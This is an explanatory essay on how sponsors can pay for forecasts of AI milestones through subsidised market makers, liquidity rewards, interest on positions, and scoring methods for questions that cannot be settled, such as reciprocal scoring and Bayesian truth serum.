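A prediction market doesn't need noise traders if someone else agrees to lose money. A regulator who wants a probability for benchmark B could fund a market maker that is expected to lose money, so that people who study the question can expect to profit. That loss is what the regulator pays for the forecast. The regulator will want to limit the loss and to have the money go to people who improve the forecast.

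### Taking turns with a scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker of this kind. His paper *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes a case in which an ordinary market fails. One person knows something about an event, and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against that person, so the price never reflects the information. A scoring rule solves this by paying the person directly, but with many forecasters the organiser has to pay each of them and then combine their answers.

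Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps one current probability that anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score for the new probability and pays the score for the old one. The usual version multiplies the log score by an amount of money, b. A trader who moves the probability of Yes from p₀ to p₁ gets

b ln(p₁/p₀) if the answer is Yes, and b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it is No.

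Suppose the regulator opens a market on benchmark B at 50%, with b = $100. A trader who moves it to 80% gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = $47.0 on Yes and loses $91.6 on No. She has to deposit the $91.6 in advance. If 80% is right, her expected gain is 0.8 × $47.0 − 0.2 × $91.6, or $19.3. In general, a trader who moves the probability to its correct value expects

b × [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

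The part in square brackets is a standard measure of the information that the new probability adds to the old one. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so someone with better information can expect to gain without finding someone to bet against.

Now suppose a second trader thinks 80% is too high and moves the probability to 70%. The last column assumes that he is right.

| | If Yes | If No | Expected result |
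|---|---|---|---|
| First trader (50% to 80%) | +$47.0 | −$91.6 | +$5.4 |
| Second trader (80% to 70%) | −$13.4 | +$40.5 | +$2.8 |
| Regulator | −$33.6 | +$51.1 | −$8.2 |

The score for 80% cancels out because the second trader pays what the first receives. The regulator therefore pays only for the difference between the opening probability and the final one, however many people trade in between. It pays the most when the final price puts certainty on the correct answer, which costs 100 × ln(1/0.5), or $69.31.

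The rule gives someone who trades only once an incentive to be honest. A person who plans to trade again might earn more by moving the price the wrong way, waiting for others to follow, and then correcting it.

### What traders see

Traders don't need to know about scores, because the same rule can work by selling shares that pay $1 each. Let y be the number of Yes shares that traders hold and z the number of No shares. The market maker keeps track of

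C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(z/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of a very small purchase of Yes shares is the rate at which C rises with y:

price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(z/b))

With no shares sold, the price is 50 cents. To raise it to 80 cents, a trader must buy 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 Yes shares, which makes e^(y/b) equal to 4. The shares cost 100 × ln 5 − 100 × ln 2 = $91.6, an average of 66 cents each. If the answer is Yes, they pay $138.6, for a profit of $47.0, as before. A trader with only $50 could raise the price only to about 70 cents, so the final price can be lower than the probability that a well-informed trader with little money would assign.

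The formula also gives the limit on the market maker's loss. If traders buy y Yes shares and no others, the market maker collects b ln(e^(y/b) + 1) − b ln 2 and owes y dollars if the answer is Yes. As y grows, b ln(e^(y/b) + 1) approaches y, so the loss approaches b ln 2 but never exceeds it. With n possible answers that start equally likely, the limit is b ln n.

This makes questions about quantities fairly cheap to subsidise. Manifold's eighteen thresholds for METR's time horizon divide the possible results into nineteen ranges. One market over those ranges, with b = $100, could cost the subsidiser at most $294. Eighteen separate Yes-or-No markets, each opening at 50%, could cost $1,248 and would be no deeper at any threshold. Their prices could also contradict each other, for example by making a horizon of at least 40 hours more likely than one of at least 30.

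Hanson's design also works for combinations of questions. Ten Yes-or-No benchmark questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a single market covering all of them would cost at most $693 to subsidise, the same as ten separate markets. Traders could then bet on whether a model will pass benchmark B if one passes benchmark A. Hanson (2007) proved in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that with the logarithmic rule such a bet leaves the probability for A unchanged. Conditional bets would suit AI milestones, which tend to arrive together, but calculating the prices can become impractically slow as the number of linked questions grows.

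### How large should b be?

A larger b makes the market deeper and raises the maximum loss in proportion. At a price of 50 cents and b = $100, buying about four shares moves the price by one cent. With b = $1,000, it takes about forty shares, and the maximum loss rises from $69 to $693.

The sponsor must also decide how much research the market should pay for. With b = $100, the hour of research in the earlier example, which moves a forecast from 65% to either 60% or 70%, earns an average of 55 cents. To raise that average to $50, the sponsor would have to set b at about $9,100.

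At that size, the opening price matters a lot. If the sponsor opened at 50%, the first trader could move the price to 65% and expect to gain about $416 for information everyone already had. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate. If the sponsor opened at 65%, it could lose up to about $9,600 if the answer is No, and it would lose about $5,900 on average if the price always ended at 0% or 100%. Both amounts are less than the $15,800 that the scoring scheme in the previous section would pay a single forecaster, and they cover everyone who trades.

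But only $50 of the $5,900 pays for the hour of research. The rest goes to people who trade on later information, including whoever is quickest to buy when a developer announces its results. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) also treats the liquidity provider's loss as the subsidy that informed traders receive for correcting out-of-date prices. It proposes a market maker whose losses are spread evenly across probabilities. That could prevent overpaying at some prices, but it wouldn't distinguish traders who studied for a week from traders who had a one-second head start. A sponsor could save money by closing the market before the answer is known. This is easier for an election than for a benchmark, because a new model may pass the benchmark on any day.

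### Which market makers have a limited loss?

Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, worked out more generally when a market maker's loss is limited. Their market maker assigns a value, called utility, to each amount of money it could end up with, and accepts any tiny bet that leaves its average utility unchanged.

The market maker's loss is limited if its utility function stops at some minimum amount of money, because no bet can take it below that amount. The loss is also limited if utility has a ceiling but no floor, because a large enough loss on one answer then reduces utility by more than any gain on another answer can make up for. Hanson's logarithmic rule belongs to this second group. A market maker that is indifferent to risk meets neither condition, and would keep selling at the same price however much it stood to lose.

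Chen and Pennock also proved that a sponsor can't get more depth at every price without risking a larger loss. Suppose the sponsor requires every one-cent price move to take at least four shares. The sponsor must then risk losing at least $50, and a market maker based on the quadratic rule behind the Brier score achieves that minimum. The logarithmic market maker can lose up to $69.3 but is deeper near 0% and 100%.

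The extra money matters for unlikely milestones. Both market makers pay an average of 50 cents to a trader who correctly moves the price from 50% to 55%. For a correct move from 1% to 5%, the quadratic market maker pays an average of 32 cents and the logarithmic one pays $4.13. A sponsor who wants to know whether an unlikely milestone has a 1% or a 5% chance should therefore prefer the logarithmic market maker.

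### Paying people to post offers

Market makers of this type were central to early prediction markets, but the major platforms now rely on order books, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026). In an order book, people post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and others accept them. To fill the book, platforms pay people to post offers.

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes how the site divides each market's daily reward pool. Once a minute, at a random moment, the site checks the order book and scores each offer by its size and its distance from the midpoint between buying and selling prices. If offers count only within 3 cents of the midpoint, an offer of 100 shares scores 44 points at 1 cent away and 11 points at 2 cents. People who post offers to both buy and sell earn more than those who post on only one side. When the midpoint is below 10 cents or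 above 90 cents, one-sided offers earn nothing.

This calculation doesn't depend on the outcome of the event, so a program can earn the reward by placing offers around the current price without a forecast for benchmark B. The reward pays directly for a narrow gap between buying and selling prices, and only indirectly for research. If someone offers 1,000 Yes shares at 51 cents, a researcher who has good reason to believe the probability is 70% can buy them and expect to gain $190. That gain comes from the person who posted the offer, so over time the rewards must cover such losses.

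Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* works similarly, with a check every second. A check counts only if both sides of the book hold enough offers, and the daily reward ranges from $1 to $1,000 per market. For some sets of markets, Kalshi also runs a *Liquidity Provider Program*, in which approved firms bid the smallest payment they would accept to keep offers posted. Professional traders can also get shares in the platforms. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Poised to Gain Stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket* reported that the size of Jump's stake in Polymarket would depend on how much trading capacity Jump supplied to Polymarket's US exchange.

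### A pilot on Polymarket

In 2023, a grant-funded project tested whether outside money could get serious questions onto Polymarket. Its organiser couldn't legally trade there, so he recruited Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the critique of platform scoring discussed earlier. They put $6,040 into six markets, using software that posted offers automatically.

| Market | Money committed | Gain or loss when reported |
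|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cutting Russia's land route to Crimea | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| A claimed room-temperature superconductor | $1,210 | −$938 |
| A North Korean nuclear test | $805 | −$454 |
| Military intervention in Niger | $455 | −$28 |
| A ceasefire in Ukraine | $305 | −$41 |
| GPT-4 having at least 500 billion parameters | $305 | +$11 |

The GPT-4 market, the only one of the six about AI, already existed but had little liquidity. It concerned the model's size, not its abilities. The organiser also wanted a market on AI regulation. Polymarket was enthusiastic at first, but its leaders came to prefer short questions that might go viral, and the company turned down some markets it had agreed to. It prepared contracts on a Libyan election and an Iranian nuclear deal but never opened them to traders. The organiser thought a larger subsidy would have given him more influence.

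He attributed about $76,300 of trading to the project and reported that each dollar of liquidity had produced $17.37 of volume. He got that figure by dividing the volume by the net loss of $4,391. Dividing by the $6,040 actually committed gives $12.63. The project measured trading but not accuracy, so neither figure shows whether the forecasts improved.

Two-thirds of the losses came from the Crimea market, and the organiser concluded that a program which always offers to trade loses heavily when prices shift. He thought such a program was useful for following a fast-moving story but a poor way to pay for research on a future event. He suggested that a human trader should instead offer large amounts at regular intervals and stay out of the market during sudden news.

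### Proposals to fund AI markets

In July 2025, an active Polymarket trader tried to raise $55,000 to subsidise ten AI markets. Polymarket was spending an average of $17,000 a day on liquidity rewards, but only $5 a day on the market for whether an AI would win gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The proposal would have paid $30 a day on each market for six months. The trader expected the extra liquidity to attract the site's most successful traders.

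He disclosed that he stood to profit from higher rewards and offered to stay out of the sponsored markets or contribute to the project himself. It is unclear whether anyone funded the plan, which also depended on Polymarket's cooperation.

The budget is about $5,500 per market. If the sponsor used that sum to cover the maximum loss of a logarithmic market maker opening at 50%, someone who correctly moved the price to 80% would have an expected profit of $1,530. The sponsor would keep whatever the traders didn't win. Liquidity rewards would pay out the full sum to people who post offers, even if nobody learned anything, but they have the practical advantage of working on an exchange that already has traders.

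Under Empiricrafting's more ambitious 2026 proposal, AI laboratories, large technology companies and donors would sponsor markets on AI capabilities and their effects on jobs, with deadlines up to five years away. The sponsorship is meant to attract the first traders, after which an active market could survive without it. The essay contrasts this with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, who were paid to take part but had no money at stake in their answers.

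By February 2026, Polymarket let anyone add rewards to any market. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000, with a limit of $100 a day, to add to the site's own rewards for ten days. According to van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, the deposit can't be withdrawn. A donor could therefore carry out most of the 2025 plan without special permission if Polymarket listed suitable questions.

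Empiricrafting thought Kalshi might soon allow sponsorship too. But in November 2026, Kalshi's published terms still gave outsiders no way to add to the rewards Kalshi paid. The rewards program was due to end on 1 January 2027, and Kalshi could change or stop it sooner.

### Does liquidity bring accuracy?

The clearest demonstration of what sponsorship can buy is a market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. On 17 February 2026, someone added about $70,000 in rewards to it, more than the trader had sought for all ten AI markets. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* reports that the amount on offer at the best prices then rose to more than 23 times its earlier level, and the number of people posting offers rose from 302 to 639. The order book could now always fill a $100,000 purchase of Yes shares, which it could rarely do before.

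Raising the price by one cent also cost nearly eight times as much, which makes a forecast harder to manipulate. But there was nothing useful to research, so the extra liquidity couldn't have produced better information. Traders who arrived the day after the rewards began had a median profit of $7.52, compared with $30.10 for earlier traders. Telonex, which sells market data, takes this as a sign that the newcomers were less skilled, though they had also had only a few days to make money.

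The episode shows a problem with paying for offers. People who post them lose money when others know more, so for any given reward they should prefer questions on which nobody is likely to learn anything. Suppose someone earning $30 a day in rewards offers 1,000 Yes shares on benchmark B at 70 cents. A developer then announces a score of 85%, and a fast trader buys all the shares before the offer can be cancelled. The person who posted the offer loses $300, or ten days of rewards. The chance of an AI milestone rarely changes much from hour to hour, which is why the 2025 proposal played down this danger. But one model release can settle several benchmark questions at once, and people have good reason to withdraw their offers when a release seems close.

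Some traders collect rewards without providing any useful service. If a platform divides $1,000 a week in proportion to trading volume, and honest traders account for $9,000 of volume, someone who trades another $9,000 between two of their own accounts collects half the money, less fees. In August 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned exchanges about this practice, known as wash trading. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agency's staff also objected to rewards that guarantee a profit or cover a market maker's losses. *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that the warning also covered promotions based on pure chance.

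This advice could make it harder to sponsor AI questions. A sponsor may want to cover the losses of someone who posts offers on an obscure benchmark, because those losses pay the researcher who trades against them. A regulator could see the promise to cover losses as an invitation to trade artificially.

Existing markets offer little evidence that liquidity by itself improves forecasts. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) examines short-term sports and financial contracts on TradeSports and finds that liquidity didn't reduce the gap between prices and outcomes, and sometimes increased it. One explanation is that people who post offers underestimate what other traders know. Their offers absorb purchases that would otherwise move the price, so the price takes longer to reflect new information. Consistent with this, people whose offers were accepted while news was arriving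 lost money on those trades on average.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers trades from November 2022 to April 2026, found that markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices had smaller forecast errors. It attributes this to the specialists who trade in obscure markets while casual traders go elsewhere. If that is right, narrowing the gap wouldn't necessarily make a market less accurate, but a subsidy that mainly attracts casual traders could.

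Large amounts of money didn't guarantee accurate prices in the 2024 US election either. Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets, with over $2 billion of trading, during the last five weeks of the campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes their finding that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges offered different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

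The randomised test by Atanasov and colleagues, described in the previous section, provides better evidence for having a market maker at all. Asterisk's result for long-running markets also favours liquidity, but it is only a correlation. Adding liquidity clearly helps a question with no offers, but it is much less clear that it helps one that already has plenty.

Sponsors can also affect what a market measures. A reader of the Empiricrafting proposal, writing as a trader, warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that suggests confidence but adds no new information. Sponsors who only pay for offers don't set the price, so an outsider who disagrees can still bet against the consensus, and the subsidy makes this easier. Sponsors' views have more effect on which questions get funded. Laboratories that all expect rapid progress might fund markets on when models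 will beat benchmarks and neglect markets on whether customers find the models useful.

A sponsor may also have its own bet in the market. TradeInformer points out that sponsors earn nothing directly from the rewards, so the most obvious reason to pay them is an existing position. Van Haaster reports a trader's concern that a well-informed sponsor could attract offers and then trade against people who don't realise how much it knows. That might make the price more accurate, but the people posting offers would demand larger rewards once they realised what was happening.

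Nobody knows how large a subsidy needs to be. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, a blog post, suggests dividing the cost of expertise by the error in the price to find how many shares a trader must be able to buy at the wrong price. If an hour's research costs $50 and the price is wrong by 5 cents, the answer is 1,000 shares. The post argues that any liquidity beyond that adds no accuracy. But a trader doesn't know the error before doing the research. If only one question in ten is mispriced by 5 cents and the others are priced correctly, each question needs enough liquidity for the trader to buy 10,000 shares, because the profit on one has to cover the research on all ten.

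Empiricrafting says that the required subsidy is unknown and proposes experiments to find it. A sponsor could choose twenty similar benchmark questions and fund ten at random, which would quickly show whether more people trade on the funded ones. Measuring the effect on accuracy would take far more questions, because even if the subsidy improved Brier scores by as much as the gap between Ann and Ben, luck alone would often produce a difference that large between two groups of ten.

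## What can be paid for when the milestone is distant or cannot be settled?

A subsidy can attract traders to a dull question, but a distant question also ties up their money for years. Someone who is sure a price is wrong may still earn more by leaving the money in a bank. If the milestone would transform the economy, she may also have little use for her winnings. Other questions never settle, so an organiser has to base forecasters' pay on something other than the outcome.

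### How far wrong a distant price can be

Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if AI has passed a certain milestone by then. The true chance of this is 5%, and a bank pays 4% interest a year, so a dollar deposited now would grow to 1.04⁵ ≈ $1.217 over the five years. The contract's price is q.

A trader who buys Yes pays q and expects to receive 5 cents. The bank would have turned the same money into 1.217q, so she gains only if

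1.217q < 0.05, which means q < 4.1 cents

A trader who buys No pays 1 − q and expects to receive 95 cents. He gains only if

1.217(1 − q) < 0.95, which means q > 21.9 cents

Traders who care only about their average return can't profit by correcting a price anywhere from about 4% to 22%, so someone who sees a price of 20% can't tell whether traders believe 20% or 5%. The table gives the corresponding range for other cases.

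| True chance | Settles in 1 year | Settles in 5 years | Settles in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% to 8.7% | 4.1% to 21.9% | 3.4% to 35.8% |
| 50% | 48.1% to 51.9% | 41.1% to 58.9% | 33.8% to 66.2% |
| 95% | 91.3% to 95.2% | 78.1% to 95.9% | 64.2% to 96.6% |

For an unlikely event, nearly all of the range lies above the true chance, because betting against the event locks up most of a dollar to win a few cents, and for a likely event nearly all of it lies below. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, traces this argument to a 2012 model by Antweiler, in which distant prices drift towards 50%. Page and Clemen found the same pattern in 2013, in more than 500,000 trades on 1,787 markets at Intrade, a former exchange. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement, but further ahead they were too high for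 unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Traders also know less about distant events, so it is hard to measure how much of the error comes from tied-up money.

A trader can sometimes get around these limits by selling before settlement. If she buys No at 80 cents and the price rises to 90 cents within a month, she makes a good return without waiting five years. But she is then betting on how soon other traders will change their minds.

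### Interest on open positions

An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money in a bet. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, at 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. Its help page, *APY on Kalshi*, lists a variable rate of 3.50%. Polymarket pays 4% on selected long-term markets, out of its own funds, according to Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi’s Weekly Volume Surge*. That report's examples are all political, including the 2028 US presidential race and the leadership of Russia and China. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* contrasts Polymarket's short list with Kalshi's policy of paying on every market. Money bet on a five-year AI question would therefore earn interest on Kalshi, but on Polymarket only if the company included that question.

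In the five-year example, suppose the exchange pays 3.5%, the bank pays 4%, and the price stays the same until settlement. The range then shrinks from 4.1%–21.9% to 4.9%–7.7%. But for a trader who would otherwise expect to earn 8% a year in shares, the range is still 3.9%–25.9%.

The exchanges also pay interest on what a position is currently worth, not on what it cost. In one of Maresca's examples, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. The trader then earns interest on $250, despite having paid $500. This penalises people who are right about a milestone long before everyone else.

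Maresca tested interest payments in a simulated market where the traders were language models. Some markets settled in four days and others in two years, with the same information available in both. The longer wait pushed prices only 0.72 percentage points further from the truth, whereas Antweiler's model predicted about 6 points and Page and Clemen had found between 4.7 and 10.9. Interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the two-year markets from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

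The experiment supports paying interest, but it is weaker evidence of how large the problem is among people. Language models tend to trade more rationally than humans do, and a model told that it likes risk may not behave like a person who does. Evidence from real markets will take years to collect. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market lasting more than 18 months had both opened and settled since Kalshi introduced interest.

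### When winning makes the prize worthless

Interest can't help if the event itself changes what money is worth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee whose manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for accuracy at the end of the quarter, the employee maximizes her expected pay by answering zero, because she collects nothing if the firm fails.

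Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, creates the same problem. It could make people so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them, or it could kill them. Suppose every trader believes there is a 40% chance of such an AI by 2035, and that a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them as it is otherwise. Someone who buys Yes at price q has a 40% chance of gaining 1 − q in devalued dollars and a 60% chance of losing q in ordinary ones. She breaks even when

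0.4 × 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.6q

This gives a price of about 6 cents for an event that everyone considers 40% likely. The price can also be too high. If people expected AI to take their jobs and leave them living on savings, a dollar might be worth twice as much to them in that world, and the price would be 57 cents.

Benchmark B doesn't have this problem, because a model can score 80% on a test without changing the value of money. The distortion is larger for more dramatic milestones, so it is worst for the questions about general AI that attract the most attention.

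### Bets paid in advance

One way around this is to pay the person who expects disaster up front, while they can still spend the money, and have them repay more if the disaster doesn't happen. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

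The terms imply a break-even probability that AI ends the world. If either man could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, $100 would grow to $129 over the thirteen years. Caplan's expected repayment is $200 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that AI ends the world. The two amounts are equal when p is 35%, so Caplan should accept if he thinks the chance is lower, and Yudkowsky if he thinks it is higher. The bet doesn't show how far either man's estimate is from 35%.

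The same arrangement would work for a milestone that makes everyone rich. A sceptic would pay the believer now, and the believer would repay a larger sum if the milestone hadn't arrived by the deadline.

Such a bet is a loan, which limits its use. Yudkowsky is borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who could borrow more cheaply from a bank would have no reason to take the bet, however pessimistic they were. Someone who badly needed cash might take it without being pessimistic. The lender also has to trust the borrower for thirteen years. An exchange normally solves that by holding both sides' money until settlement, but then the borrower couldn't spend it.

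### Do interest rates contain a forecast of AI?

People already borrow and lend for decades at a time, in the bond market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates (rates after inflation) therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people thought either was likely, they would save less and borrow more, and rates would rise. A simple version of the economics is

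r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their spending, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 3% when there is no risk of extinction. It would be 31% if expected growth were 30% a year, and 5% with ordinary growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues wrote when long-term real rates were low, and concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about thirty years.

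The argument uses prices from an enormous market, so nobody has to write a question or wait for settlement. It works best against the view that investors are nearly certain of a boom. Suppose investors expect either 2% growth for thirty years or a boom that leaves them ten times richer by the end, with γ equal to 1. If they were certain of the boom, that would add 5.7 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, but a 20% chance of it would add only 0.6. A 20% chance of extinction within the thirty years would add 0.7. Changes in government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide effects that small.

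People also might not save less. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, and so might investors who expect AI to make capital extremely profitable. The extra saving would push interest rates down or at least slow their rise.

Another objection is that an investor who sees the mistake may not profit from it. She can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds, but she gains only when other investors agree with her. If they agree only as the AI arrives, she makes money just as it stops mattering. Chow and colleagues reply that she could also borrow cheaply and spend the money now, and that other investors might agree with her years before the AI arrives. But few people can borrow large sums for thirty years at the government's rate, so those who expect transformative AI may have little influence on bond prices.

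### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some questions can never be settled. Nobody will ever observe how much slower AI progress would have been under a policy that no government adopted, and people will never agree on exactly how "rapid" a decade's progress was.

A proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts when the question has only a small chance of being settled. As Lehmann notes, that chance multiplies every expected payment by the same number, so the best report doesn't change. But it also reduces the expected reward. With only a 10% chance that anyone will check the answer, the organiser who had to offer $20,000 per point of Brier score for an hour's research must now offer $200,000. The chance of a check must also be the same whatever the answer is, or forecasters will lean towards the answer that is easier to confirm.

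When there is no chance of settling a milestone, an organiser can pay forecasters for matching each other's answers. But they may then report what they expect others to say rather than what they believe. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two people label a picture and earn points if their labels match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx has reason to write only "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

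Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried to overcome this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Their method works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Members of each team share their research and discuss the question.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays more to people whose prediction is closer to that median, measured by the squared difference.

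If the other team researches the question carefully and reports what it finds, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same research. But a lazy answer can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too.

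Private information is a harder problem for AI questions. Suppose a forecaster hears from a friend at a laboratory that an unreleased model has done well on benchmark B, and raises her estimate from 60% to 80%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the other team's median will reflect the same news, and otherwise expects it to be 60%. Her best report is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60%, or 65%, so the organiser sees only 5 points of her 20-point increase.

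Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will. This reasoning works for an obscure article, but outsiders don't each have a 10% chance of finding a laboratory secret. Whoever finds the information must also persuade enough teammates to move the median forecast.

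### The experiment and its limits

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups and gave five people in each group a $100 bonus.

| Who won the bonuses | Typical error of the middle estimate | Typical error of the full range | Median time spent |
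|---|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Those closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

The errors are standardised so that the random-bonus group averages zero, and lower is better. Both accuracy rewards clearly beat the random bonus. On middle estimates, paying people to match the superforecasters worked as well as paying for the truth. It did slightly worse on the full range, and that difference was statistically significant.

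Lehmann points out that this differed slightly from the method. The participants predicted the answers of a panel of experts who were competing to match the real outcomes and didn't have to predict anyone in return. Participants could reasonably assume that the panel would be close to the truth. Two teams that only predict each other have no such link to the real outcomes. The questions were also about the next few weeks, with plenty of public data, so the result doesn't show that the method works for AI in 2040.

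In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined forecast for that year without new policies was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring can therefore pay skilled teams well for agreeing closely with each other even when both their forecasts are far too low.

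Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15%. This difference is fairly small, but these forecasters had a reputation for accuracy and little chance to practise gaming the system.

### Reciprocal scoring on existential risk

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes attaching a reciprocal question to every long-term forecast. Forecasters would estimate the chance of an event by 2045, for example, and also predict another team's estimate. They would learn within days how well they had done on the second task. The paper treats this method as a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it reduces noise and bias and helps predict things that people can check. It also recommends asking about early warning signs that can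 be checked soon, are closely linked to the distant outcome, and don't all measure the same thing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear war, climate and disease. Astral Codex Ten explains that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so most of the money rewarded participants for making persuasive arguments, predicting smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, or guessing what others would forecast (reciprocal scoring).

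By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the experts put it at 3%. A forecaster trying to match either group should answer close to that group's figure, whatever they believe themselves, so the organiser's choice of reference group would largely determine the answer. Even waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the dispute, because if humanity survives, the two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.00002 and 0.0009, which hardly differ. A good record on other subjects isn't enough to choose between the groups either, since the superforecasters' estimates of the cost of training a leading AI model soon proved too low.

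### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) tries to reward people for unpopular beliefs as well as common ones. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

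with a separate reward for predicting the shares well. Suppose an organiser asks AI researchers whether current methods can lead to general AI. Everyone predicts that 25% will say Yes, but 40% do. Each Yes then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47, and each No scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A researcher who holds the minority view can therefore expect to do well, as long as she thinks it is more widespread than people realise. In theory she usually will think so, because whatever convinced her has probably convinced others.

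This argument requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, interpret evidence in the same way, and expect each other to be honest. Lehmann reports that in practice people often start from very different beliefs. Respondents can also earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers. In a 2014 experiment, Gao and colleagues had people repeatedly play peer prediction, a simpler relative of the truth serum. The players soon learned to coordinate, and gave fewer honest answers than people paid a flat fee.

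The formula is also so hard to explain that researchers have mostly told people only that honesty will earn them the most. That message works surprisingly well. In one experiment, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings, while those answering a hypothetical question claimed they would give 77%. A group told that honest answers paid best said 47%. But this shows that the message works, not that the formula does. Professional forecasters would probably check the promise, which Lehmann notes isn't strictly true because it depends on what everybody else does.

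### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the missing answer with the last forecast in a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and enter their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market ends. The organiser then uses the final forecast, r, to pay the earlier traders. Someone who moved the probability of Yes from p₀ to p₁ receives

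b × [r ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

This is Hanson's market scoring rule with the final forecast, r, in place of the outcome. With b = $100, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains $16.70 if the final forecast is 80% and loses $17.19 if it is 40%. If everyone just repeats 50%, nobody earns anything, which is an improvement on schemes that pay people simply for agreeing.

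A trader near the end could profit by misleading the person who makes the final forecast, so the last few traders receive a flat fee. Earlier traders expect enough new information to arrive before the market ends to remove the effect of any false report they make. If the organiser wants about 40 traders whose pay depends on the final forecast and 10 on flat fees, the market should have a 1 in 50 chance of ending after each forecast.

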